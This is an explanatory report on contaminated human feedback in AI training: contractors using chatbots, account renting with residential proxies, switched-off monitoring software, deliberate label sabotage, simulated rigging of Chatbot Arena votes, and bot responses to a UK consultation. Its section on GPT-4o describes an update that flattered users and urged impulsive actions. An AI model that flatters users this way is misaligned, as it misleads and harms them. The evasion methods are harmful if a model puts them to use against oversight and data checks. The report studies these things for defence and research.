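Some of the accusations are certainly correct. One contractor, who admitted having "needed a little boost" from AI, showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. But nobody outside the vendors knows how many accusations are wrong. Plenty of people use em dashes, and some honest contractors work fast. Contractors often post examples on Slack and ask whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes, but the people answering are judging by the same signs. Reviewers also keep their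 reasons secret, which makes it harder for an innocent person to respond.

The rules could get honest contractors into trouble. Mercor, the vendor that two of Cox's sources worked for, has published guidance that allows contractors to use a chatbot to correct their grammar and lightly adjust their phrasing, but not to judge responses. A contractor who followed this guidance could still submit text that sounds like a chatbot's. Individual projects may be stricter, and the reviewers in Cox's documents are not allowed to use even Grammarly, a writing assistant.

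Vendors sometimes ban workers by mistake. Scale kept spreadsheets that labelled some workers as cheating and listed others as "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Another data vendor, iMerit, says in its policy *AI Training & Integrity* that people removed for using a chatbot can appeal and send more information. An appeal is more useful if the worker knows what the evidence was.

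Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's summary of the article (2026). Cox links the story to model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) points out that Cox's report does not prove this has happened to OpenAI's models.

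Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and either chose responses at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. This is potentially worse than using a chatbot. When there are two responses, a saboteur contradicts the sincere answer every time, so sabotage raises the flip rate twice as much as random clicking, which contradicts it half the time on average. A saboteur must also read the responses to find the worst one, so a check for fast work would probably miss the sabotage. The contractor doubted that their choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating the results too.

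### What researchers do when they notice AI use

Academic researchers have been more open about the problem. Velutharambath and colleagues ran a survey from August 2025 to March 2026, and 44 of the 100 researchers with relevant experience said they had seen AI-written answers in their data.

This is a share of researchers, not of answers, so it can be high even if AI use is rare. If each answer has a 1% chance of being AI-written, the chance that a study with 200 answers contains at least one is 1 - 0.99^200, or about 87%. Researchers would not notice every case, but anyone who had run several studies would have had many chances to see one. 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience had seen one.

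Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may also have attracted researchers who were already worried about AI use. It covered only written answers, so it doesn't show how often workers ask a chatbot which of two replies to choose.

The 44 researchers who had noticed AI use relied on much the same signs as the reviewers of OpenAI's contractors. Sixty-four percent mentioned an AI-like writing style, and the same share mentioned unusually fast work. Only 11% had used automatic detectors. In about a fifth of cases, workers had volunteered that they used AI, which is much better evidence.

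Some of these researchers had responded in more than one way. Fifty-seven percent had excluded the suspect answers, 27% had kept them with a label, and 25% had set them aside for separate analysis. Another 14% had kept them as they were, so later users of those datasets would have no way to tell that the suspect answers were there. Thirty-nine percent had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers, and 30% had taken no action against anyone. In the ChatGPT-history study, researchers on Prolific approved nearly all of the AI-assisted submissions, so these rejections are probably a small fraction of the cases.

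Forty-one of the 44 had expected AI use, and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Both are weak protection, since many workers ignore warnings and a good AI agent passes attention checks. Nine of this survey's own 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, although nobody had told them not to.

### Higher pay and stricter monitoring

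AI training work can pay much more than surveys. International Business Times reports rates above $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments. But in 2023, some reviewers of Bard's answers earned as little as $14 an hour and had to work very fast, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

High pay makes cheating more profitable if nobody notices. In the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, the expert-built agent passed every test it attempted but cost far more to run than the survey paid. At $50 an hour, though, the 22.5 minutes it took would earn $18.75, about three times its running cost. A cheat using such an agent would profit unless the vendor refused to pay about two-thirds of the time. This comparison is rough because the expert built the agent for a survey, not for rating work.

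But a well-paid contractor has more to lose. Someone who works 20 hours a week at $50 an hour loses $1,000 a week if the vendor dismisses them, while a survey respondent whose answers fail a check may lose only a dollar. The threat of dismissal is weaker if the contractor expects the work to disappear anyway. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a Mercor project that paused two days after one woman joined and was then cancelled. Mercor also ended a project for Meta that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16.

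Vendors try to make up for this by supervising workers more closely. Before she could start, the woman whose project was cancelled had to do an on-camera interview with an AI, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. The software, Insightful, records working time and takes a few screenshots an hour while the timer is running, according to Mercor's rules on monitoring and conduct. Mercor can reduce or take back pay for work that breaks its rules. Mercor, whose clients pay by the hour, adopted the software after finding "work fraud" among its remote workers, according to a customer story on People Managing People, a management website.

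Hourly pay should encourage careful work. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. But hourly pay also rewards people for working slowly, so vendors set target times, and a tight target gives workers a reason to rush again.

Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who had to invent requests that a chatbot could not fulfil. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, the monitoring software, then asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder and had another chatbot check whether it sounded AI-written.

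Monitoring can also make honest workers look dishonest. Another worker, a former television producer, was so worried about missing his targets that he turned off the timer while reading instructions and sometimes finished tasks unpaid. His recorded times would have been shorter than his real ones, and unusually fast work is one sign of AI use.

### Rented accounts

People still trade accounts despite identity checks, as they did earlier on Mechanical Turk. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people offered accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The groups also traded Prolific accounts, so the same market serves people who want to answer surveys. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a Business Insider investigation found at least 100 Facebook groups selling AI training accounts, and Facebook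 removed about 40 of them.

Outlier pays more in rich countries, which makes a European or American account valuable to someone in Kenya or India. One reporter posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in the reporter's name. The man connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. The reporter received the verification code and stopped when Outlier asked for his photo ID. A real accomplice could have uploaded the ID and let the man do the work.

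In July 2026, Mercor began blocking people who sign in through VPNs or proxies. Residential proxies could also defeat this protection. They are harder to recognise than commercial VPNs, and workers told AlgorithmWatch that they used residential proxies for this reason.

When the reporters advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in exchange for 40% of its earnings, six people in Kenya discussed the job with them. One said the Canadian owner of another account was already giving him 50%. These claims are hard to verify in a market full of fraud, and one seller took $100 from a reporter without handing over an account. But Outlier was catching at least some people, including a man who complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour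 for fraud.

Labels from a rented account are not necessarily bad. Someone in Nairobi who reads both replies and chooses honestly has given a sincere human judgement, so the label doesn't count towards the contamination rate. But a customer that paid for the opinion of a Canadian or a chemist still hasn't received it. Workers who rent accounts have some reason to be careful, and one told the reporters that poor work was getting many accounts suspended.

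### The missing contamination rate

No AI company or data vendor has published a contamination rate for a commercial feedback dataset. The reporting on Bulba and on OpenAI's contractors gives no rate, and Mercor publishes its rules and the penalties for breaking them, but not how often people break them. Anthropic released its helpfulness data from 2022, but the 63% agreement figure reflects honest disagreement as well as carelessness.

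The number of dismissals would not be enough to calculate the contamination rate. Suppose a vendor dismisses 200 of its 10,000 contractors for using AI. If those people produced few labels, or the vendor deleted their work, they might account for much less than 2% of the final dataset. If others used AI without getting caught, the contamination rate could be far higher. An outsider would need to know how many bad labels each person produced, how many the vendor removed and how many its reviewers missed.

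Estimates of chatbot use in online surveys are a poor guide to its use in paid AI training work. The ChatGPT histories of Prolific workers showed that they used it on about 1% of submissions, but those workers were mostly doing short studies for much less money. Contractors who spend hours on each task have more reason to seek help, but also more reason to fear dismissal, so their rate could be higher or lower.

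Vendors have little incentive to publish their contamination rates. Dzieza points out that they sell verified human expertise, and employees of these companies told him that screening out AI-written work is a constant battle. A vendor that reported a rate of 5% could lose customers to a competitor that had never measured its own.

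## Public votes and ratings of chatbot answers

Data vendors keep their contractors' labels private, but Chatbot Arena's large collection of judgements about chatbots is partly public. Anyone can use the website to compare two AI models for free. It opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and was later renamed LMArena. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) reports that it became Arena in January 2026.

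A visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The site names the models only after the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Voters get free use of the models instead of pay. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports that they had cast about two million votes by October 2024.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that connects a reward model's scores to raters' choices, to turn the votes into scores and ranks the chatbots by them. Each chatbot gets a single score, rather than a separate one for each response. Leaving ties aside, a chatbot that scores 0.1 higher than another should win about 52.5% of the votes between them.

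AI companies use Arena's ranking as publicity, and Google's chief scientist cited a high place on it as proof of a successful release. Researchers who build automatic chatbot tests check their results against the ranking. They have also used Arena's votes to train and evaluate reward models, so a bad vote can end up as a bad preference label.

### How far bad votes can move a model

Zhao and colleagues used the largest set of votes that Arena had released, 55,000 comparisons among 64 models. They assumed these votes were all correct, then corrupted some and recalculated the ranking. To imitate careless voters, they replaced a share of the votes with random ones. To imitate hostile voters, they changed a share to favour a model that someone wanted to promote. They tracked the ranks of three models. In the table, a smaller number is a better rank.

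| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 10% random votes | 1% hostile votes | 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21 | 21 | 21 | 23 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 | 38 | 41 | 34 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 39 | 39 | 34 | 36 | 28 or 30 |

The last entry is uncertain because the paper gives the new rank as 28 but also reports a rise of nine places, which would make the new rank 30.

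Changes of a place or two in this table mean little. When 1% of the votes were hostile, Llama-2-7B-Chat fell two places, even though the hostile voters were trying to raise its rank. Zhao and colleagues report a single rank for each setting, without a margin of error, so even the five-place changes from random voting may be partly due to chance.

Random votes lifted one model by five places, lowered another by five and left the third where it was, whereas the larger dose of hostile votes lifted all three. The formula for the error in a contaminated percentage, c(q - p), predicts this pattern. Here c is the share of votes that are contaminated, q is the percentage of those votes that go to the model, and p is the percentage of sincere votes that do. Suppose p is 50%. If 10% of the votes are random, q is also 50% and the expected error is zero. If 10% are hostile and all go to the model, q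 is 100% and the model's share of the vote rises to 55%.

Random votes could still reorder the models because each had few votes and many models in the middle of a leaderboard have similar scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 5,500 comparisons, or about 1,800 each. More votes would reduce this chance reordering, but not the boost from a 10% share of hostile votes.

Two studies in 2025 used more realistic numbers of votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues built an offline copy of the leaderboard from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They found that adding only hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues also used an offline simulation and estimated that altering the leaderboard would take roughly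 a thousand votes.

A thousand votes, less than 0.06% of 1.7 million, could still change a model's rank. Each vote involves only two models, so the average model in Min and colleagues' data had about 26,000 votes. If a model had won half of those and then received 1,000 extra votes, all in its favour, its share would rise from 50% to 51.9%, which could easily move it above a close rival. The contamination rate for that model would be 3.7%, more than 60 times the rate for the whole dataset, so a platform that reported only the overall rate would make the problem look trivial.

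These are simulations, and they don't show that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard.

### Arena's defences

By 2024, Arena was using commercial bot detection. It also limited the number of votes from each IP address and compared each user's votes with past voting patterns. Zhao and colleagues tested the bot detection in October 2024 by submitting 100 automated votes to the live site, and it did not stop them. The researchers voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model.

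Most of these checks look for bots, so a bored person who clicks at random can pass them. A single careless vote is also nearly impossible to identify, because two sincere people may disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time, and the students agreed little more than chance would predict. If Arena threw out every vote that differed from the majority, it would lose many honest ones.

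Zhao and colleagues think it may be easier to identify careless users. Two sincere people may disagree about one pair of answers but still rank the models similarly overall, so a user whose overall ranking looks random is suspect. This works only for people who vote often. The researchers also suggest asking voters to explain their votes in writing, which might make them think harder. But paid contractors already have chatbots write their explanations, and an unpaid voter could do the same or just leave.

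Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on stronger defences, which their analysis found made manipulation substantially more expensive. Their paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), recommends measures including identity checks for voters. These checks would help against one person casting many votes, but Arena depends on visitors being able to start voting with almost no effort. Min and colleagues tried several defences in their simulation and concluded that Arena needed better ones.

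Arena's own rules may also have made cheating easier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform, reports that Arena told companies when it would start testing their models and what aliases it would use. The study did not investigate whether anyone took advantage of this.

The best-documented change to Arena's rules since then followed a dispute that involved no wrongdoing by voters. In 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 model, which it had tuned to appeal to voters, and the model reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes how users then found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies that had won votes.

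The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company to confirm in writing that a model it enters before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The rule makes the ranking apply to a model people can use, but a company can still release the emoji-filled version to everyone.

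According to The Decoder, *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that Arena go further by keeping every tested version visible, however badly it did, and limiting how many versions a company could enter at once. A company that can test many versions privately and publish only the best score will benefit from luck, even if every vote is sincere.

### The consultation with 90,835 suspected bots

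Hostile responses can also outnumber sincere ones. In October 2023, the British government opened an online consultation on smoking and youth vaping, including whether to restrict disposable vapes. It did not pay respondents. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that 118,756 responses arrived in eight weeks and that officials rejected 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots.

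The officials flagged responses containing data that no one filling in the form by hand could have produced. Many were duplicates, sent in rapid succession from a few IP addresses.

Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their article the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale automated interference in a public health consultation. Bot Mutiny's news report on the article, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), says that all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and none contained written comments. Over 99.9% of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

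Among the responses that officials accepted, 79.6% supported restrictions, 18% opposed them and the rest were unsure. Using 18% for the accepted responses and 100% for the flagged ones, the share opposed in the full set would be about

0.235 × 18% + 0.765 × 100% = 80.7%

Maani and Gilmore calculate 81.3%, probably because some genuine respondents skipped the question. With either figure, the flagged responses would have turned a large majority in favour of restrictions into a large majority against.

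Maani and Gilmore could not verify the flagging. The health department gave them only the answers and refused to release the technical data behind the flagging, such as where the responses came from. The near-unanimous answers look suspicious, but that alone does not prove that bots sent them. Campaigns often ask real supporters to submit identical responses, and a campaign website that forwarded them in bulk might leave some of the same traces as bots. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. The government says it identified the bot responses unambiguously, and the impossible form data supports this, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

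Nobody has established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore say the scale and consistency of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, which they compare with earlier efforts by the tobacco industry. However, among people who disclosed links to that industry and answered the question on disposable vapes, 64% supported restrictions. Their public answers are weak evidence of what the industry wanted, and the consultation did not ask about links to vape companies, which had more to lose from restrictions.

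The Guardian described the senders as AI bots but did not identify the technology, and ticking the same boxes 90,000 times doesn't require AI. The department told the newspaper that its controls "worked effectively in this case", which seems fair, given how crude the responses were. A campaign using a modern chatbot could answer every question and give a different argument each time, so the check for impossible form data might not detect it.

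### Cheating for pay and cheating for influence

People who fill in surveys for money usually don't care about the results, and give easy or welcome answers to as many surveys as possible. A manipulator, who wants to influence a result, needs only one survey or leaderboard and chooses the answer that moves it most. In the formula, a paid cheat's q depends on habits such as saying yes, while a manipulator can set q at 0% or 100%, whichever does the most damage for a given contamination rate.

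Trap questions catch paid cheats because of those habits. A manipulator can pass them by answering truthfully, for example that they have never visited the space station, and lie only on the question they want to influence.

Refusing to pay for bad answers is no deterrent when nobody was paying for them. Suppose that a manipulator needs n votes to count, that casting each one costs k, and that the platform discards a share d of them. The total cost is then

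nk/(1 - d)

The cheapest commercial AI agent set-up in Rilla and colleagues' tests cost about 4 cents per survey. If a vote cost the same, 1,000 votes would cost $40. If the platform discarded 90% of the manipulator's votes, getting 1,000 counted would cost $400. An AI company might consider a higher rank worth far more than that. These figures are rough because voting on Arena is a different task from completing a survey, but they suggest that cost won't be much of an obstacle unless a platform discards nearly all of a manipulator's votes.

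Manipulators have to push many votes in the same direction on the same question, and a platform can look for that pattern across accounts. People who cheat for money can more easily avoid this kind of detection because their answers may be spread over hundreds of unrelated studies, where no single researcher sees more than a few.

One person can also have both motives. The contractor who deliberately chose the worst responses in AI training work was earning wages while trying to spoil the model.

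### Sincere ratings that made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

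OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. According to the company's early assessment, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

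Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64. If the scores stay the same but each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training will make the model flatter people more.

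OpenAI does not say how much of the change came from users' ratings. It also mentions efforts to use fresher data and make better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and says each change had looked beneficial on its own. The case is therefore good evidence that sincere ratings can contribute to a bad result, but not that they would have produced this one alone.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its account does not blame fraud. Removing every bot and careless user would have left the same bias, because the ratings measured whether people liked an answer at that moment, while OpenAI also wanted answers that were correct and good for users.

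OpenAI partly repeated the mistake in its tests before release. It tried the update on a small number of users and judged it by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Those users seemed to like it. A test that relies on the same kind of approval as the training will tend to reward the same flattery, however many users take part.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers. It has since said it will add such a test and block a release over behaviour problems, even when the user ratings look good.

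## Telling bad feedback from honest disagreement

The users whose ratings pushed ChatGPT towards flattery were mostly sincere, and so are many paid raters whose labels contradict each other. Researchers often say that 20% to 40% of preference labels are "noisy". That figure mostly measures disagreement, though it sounds like a contamination rate.

### Where the 20% to 40% figure comes from

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) gave this range in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, after collecting noise rates from earlier studies. Only one of their entries, 19% to 37%, is for human raters. The rest are for chatbots and reward models, and in many of them "noise" means that the machine disagreed with a human label. For example, in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tested its reward models on human choices held back from training. The models failed to predict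 about 36% of those choices, and Gao and colleagues list these errors as noise, although Meta used the human choices as the correct answers.

The human figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots. Two people judging the same pair of answers agreed 81% of the time excluding ties, and 63% counting a tie as a third verdict, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. Gao and colleagues attribute the noise to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues considered their raters more skilled than crowd workers, and they measured agreement between raters, not accuracy.

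Suppose every pair had a right answer and each person missed it 11% of the time. Two people would agree when both were right or both were wrong, which happens 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of the time. So even if mistakes caused all the disagreement, the flip rate would be about 11%, not 19%. The agreement rate would be the same if nobody made a mistake but, on every pair, 89% of people sincerely preferred one answer and 11% preferred the other.

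Other results suggest that much of the disagreement came from comparisons between responses of similar quality. Agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters rose from 70% when the two chatbots were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. If a tenth of the human votes had been random clicks, agreement could not have passed 95% even on the easiest pairs, so probably few of the votes were random. Meta's raters also agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different.

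Some of the raters' choices were mistakes or weakly held opinions. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement, and the raters were willing to change their answer in 34% of cases. Some may also have given up a good choice because GPT-4's explanation was fluent.

Later work has stated the figure more strongly. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers, among others, for the claim that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open datasets "may be corrupted", which a reader could easily take to mean fraud.

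Software estimates vary even more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag suspicious labels in five datasets. It flagged between 1.44% and 47.77% of the labels, depending on the dataset. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it flagged 38.97% of 321,600 items. The dataset has only about half that many comparisons, so Pan and colleagues probably split each pair and treated each response as good or bad by itself. This would make many honest labels look wrong, since a response can win just because the other one was worse.

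### Answers without a settled opinion

Some labels carry almost no information even though the rater was trying to answer. Survey researchers call these non-attitudes, answers that people give without a settled opinion, often to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers on some issues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data has the same problem, and they audited two datasets to look for it.

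In the first dataset, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of similar items, each pair scored by one person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. However, only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same reply. In the other 71, the person may have had a good reason to score the replies differently.

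Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", opinions that people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In four other cases the rater had apparently misread the task, and in one the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view. The researchers don't report how many identical items received similar scores, so we can tell from these cases that people contradict themselves, but not how often.

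The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement about which subjects people could plausibly have opinions on. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk as non-attitudes, partly because they could not imagine a real preference about such replies. But someone who moved the slider without reading could also rate the same greeting 10 one day and 100 another. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. This is weak evidence against carelessness, since most of Pew's bogus respondents also passed an attention check.

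The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people on Prolific to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the audit compared prompts with similar meanings. Across three pairs that one of the auditors judged equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The rater may not have known enough about reactors to recognise the second request as dangerous.

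### What happened when the audit filtered raters

According to the audit's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. The appendix supports smaller effects.

The 13 points are the difference between the mean scores of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view of whether a prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these together, which gives 28 changes, or about 18.7%.

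Even the 11% is hard to interpret, because the audit does not report how many verdicts would change if the researchers kept only a random half of the raters. Some probably would, since Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm.

A bigger problem is what "inconsistent" means here. The researchers had chatbots sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they then calculated

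inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

Suppose one rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 (variance 800), and another scores them 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80 (variance 14). If a random set of either rater's scores would have a variance of 800, their inconsistency ratios are 1 and about 0.02. The dataset deliberately includes both mild and dangerous prompts, so the first rater may have read them more carefully, despite counting as far less consistent.

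Raters with high ratios also tended to see less harm (a correlation of -0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues think this suggests that inconsistent judgements push results towards leniency. It could equally mean that strict raters give a high harm score to almost anything on a sensitive subject while lenient raters judge case by case, and nobody has shown that either group was right.

The filter removed a point of view, so a developer who used it would train a stricter model while believing they had removed only noise. It probably did not exclude any particular demographic group, though. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, but raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency.

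Filtering can still help. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained one reward model on the easiest-to-learn half of a helpfulness dataset and another on all of it, then used each to train a chatbot. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first chatbot beat reference answers 40.7% of the time and the second 32.0%. But the pairs they left out included many that people find hard to tell apart, so the gain doesn't prove that the missing labels were wrong. They also warn that a model choosing its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their filter improves a reward model. A filter that sounds strict can also backfire, as Pew's voter-file matching did.

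A fairer way to measure consistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, is to show raters some of the same pairs again later. Someone with an unusual but settled view will usually repeat their earlier choice, while someone clicking at random will repeat it only about half the time. But an honest rater may choose differently the second time when the replies are close in quality, and a rater who always picks the longer reply will look perfectly consistent.

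### Estimating reliability from agreement

If several people label the same pairs, a developer can estimate each person's reliability without knowing the right answers. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. It starts with the majority's answers, scores each rater against them, weights the votes by those scores to get better answers, and repeats until the results stop changing.

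Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal label the same 1,000 pairs.

| Who agreed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three | 490 |
| Ann and Ben, against Cal | 330 |
| Ann and Cal, against Ben | 90 |
| Ben and Cal, against Ann | 90 |

Ann and Ben were each in the majority in 490 + 330 + 90 = 910 pairs, and Cal in 670. The first estimates of their accuracy are therefore 91%, 91% and 67%.

The estimate of Cal's accuracy is too high because his own vote helped decide which answers counted as right. On the 180 pairs where Ann and Ben disagreed, their equally reliable votes cancel out, so Cal's vote decided the majority. He was therefore counted as right on all 180, but someone with an accuracy of 67% would be right on only about 121. We would also expect him to be right on about 488 of the 490 pairs where everyone agreed and about 6 of the 330 where he stood alone. His new total is 488 + 6 + 121, or 615. With further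 rounds, the totals settle at 600 for Cal and 900 each for Ann and Ben.

The developer can then overrule a majority. Suppose Ann chooses A, while Cal and an equally unreliable colleague, Dee, choose B. The odds that a rater is right are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for Ann and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each of the others. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being right.

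The full method can also estimate a separate error rate for each possible true answer, which helps identify raters who favour one answer regardless of which is right. But the calculation depends on each pair having a right answer and on raters making mistakes independently.

### When many raters make the same mistake

Suppose five people label the 1,000 pairs. Ann and Ben are still right 90% of the time, but the other three copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. Because those three always agree, they form the majority on every pair. The method scores those three at 100% and Ann and Ben at 66%, because Ann and Ben each match the chatbot only when both are right or both are wrong (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Further rounds don't help, because the method gives overwhelming weight to raters who look perfect. The final labels are wrong 30% of the time, while Ann's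 alone would have been wrong 10% of the time.

The developer could notice a problem, because Ann and Ben agree on 820 pairs, whereas two independent raters with 66% accuracy would agree on only about 551. But the developer couldn't tell from this who is making shared mistakes, since Ann and Ben could be the ones using a chatbot.

Raters who use different chatbots can make the same mistakes too. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them by repeating the items in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude, which come from different companies, each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, so they made the same mistake on at least 19. GPT-4 preferred it in only two. These were 2023 models, and newer ones may be less likely to make this mistake.

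On votes from Chatbot Arena, the three chatbots agreed with each other 94% to 96% of the time, leaving out ties, but with human voters only 83% to 87% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method would therefore rate the chatbots as more reliable than the people. The chatbots may have been more reliable, because individual voters have different tastes, but a bias shared by all three would produce the same pattern.

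The method can also wrongly discount an honest minority. Suppose seven of ten raters like short answers and three like detailed ones. The two groups agree on 500 of 1,000 pairs, disagree on the rest, and nobody makes a mistake. The method would estimate the seven's accuracy at 100% and the three's at 50%, the same as random guessing, so the three's votes would get no weight.

The developer could rule out random clicking by checking whether the three raters agree with each other, because random clickers would agree only about half the time. But three people using the same chatbot would also agree. To tell them apart from an honest minority, the developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as records of copying and pasting or a conversation with the raters. Known-answer pairs, where the better output is already agreed, can help show which group is making mistakes.

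### Could stress bias a whole workforce?

Raters might also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work with distressing material for long periods may start to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a whole team shifted in this way, its members would still agree with each other, and a reward model trained on their labels would still do well when tested on more of their labels.

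As with any contaminated percentage, the bias equals the share of labels affected times the average shift in those labels. If stress affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply on those labels, that reply's overall share rises by 0.2 × 15, or three percentage points.

Similar raters also provide less information than their number suggests. If they work in groups of n, and the correlation between the answers of people in the same group is ρ, the effective number of raters is

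total raters / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within each group, the effective sample size is 1,000/20.9, or about 48. For a result near 50%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, instead of three with 1,000 independent raters.

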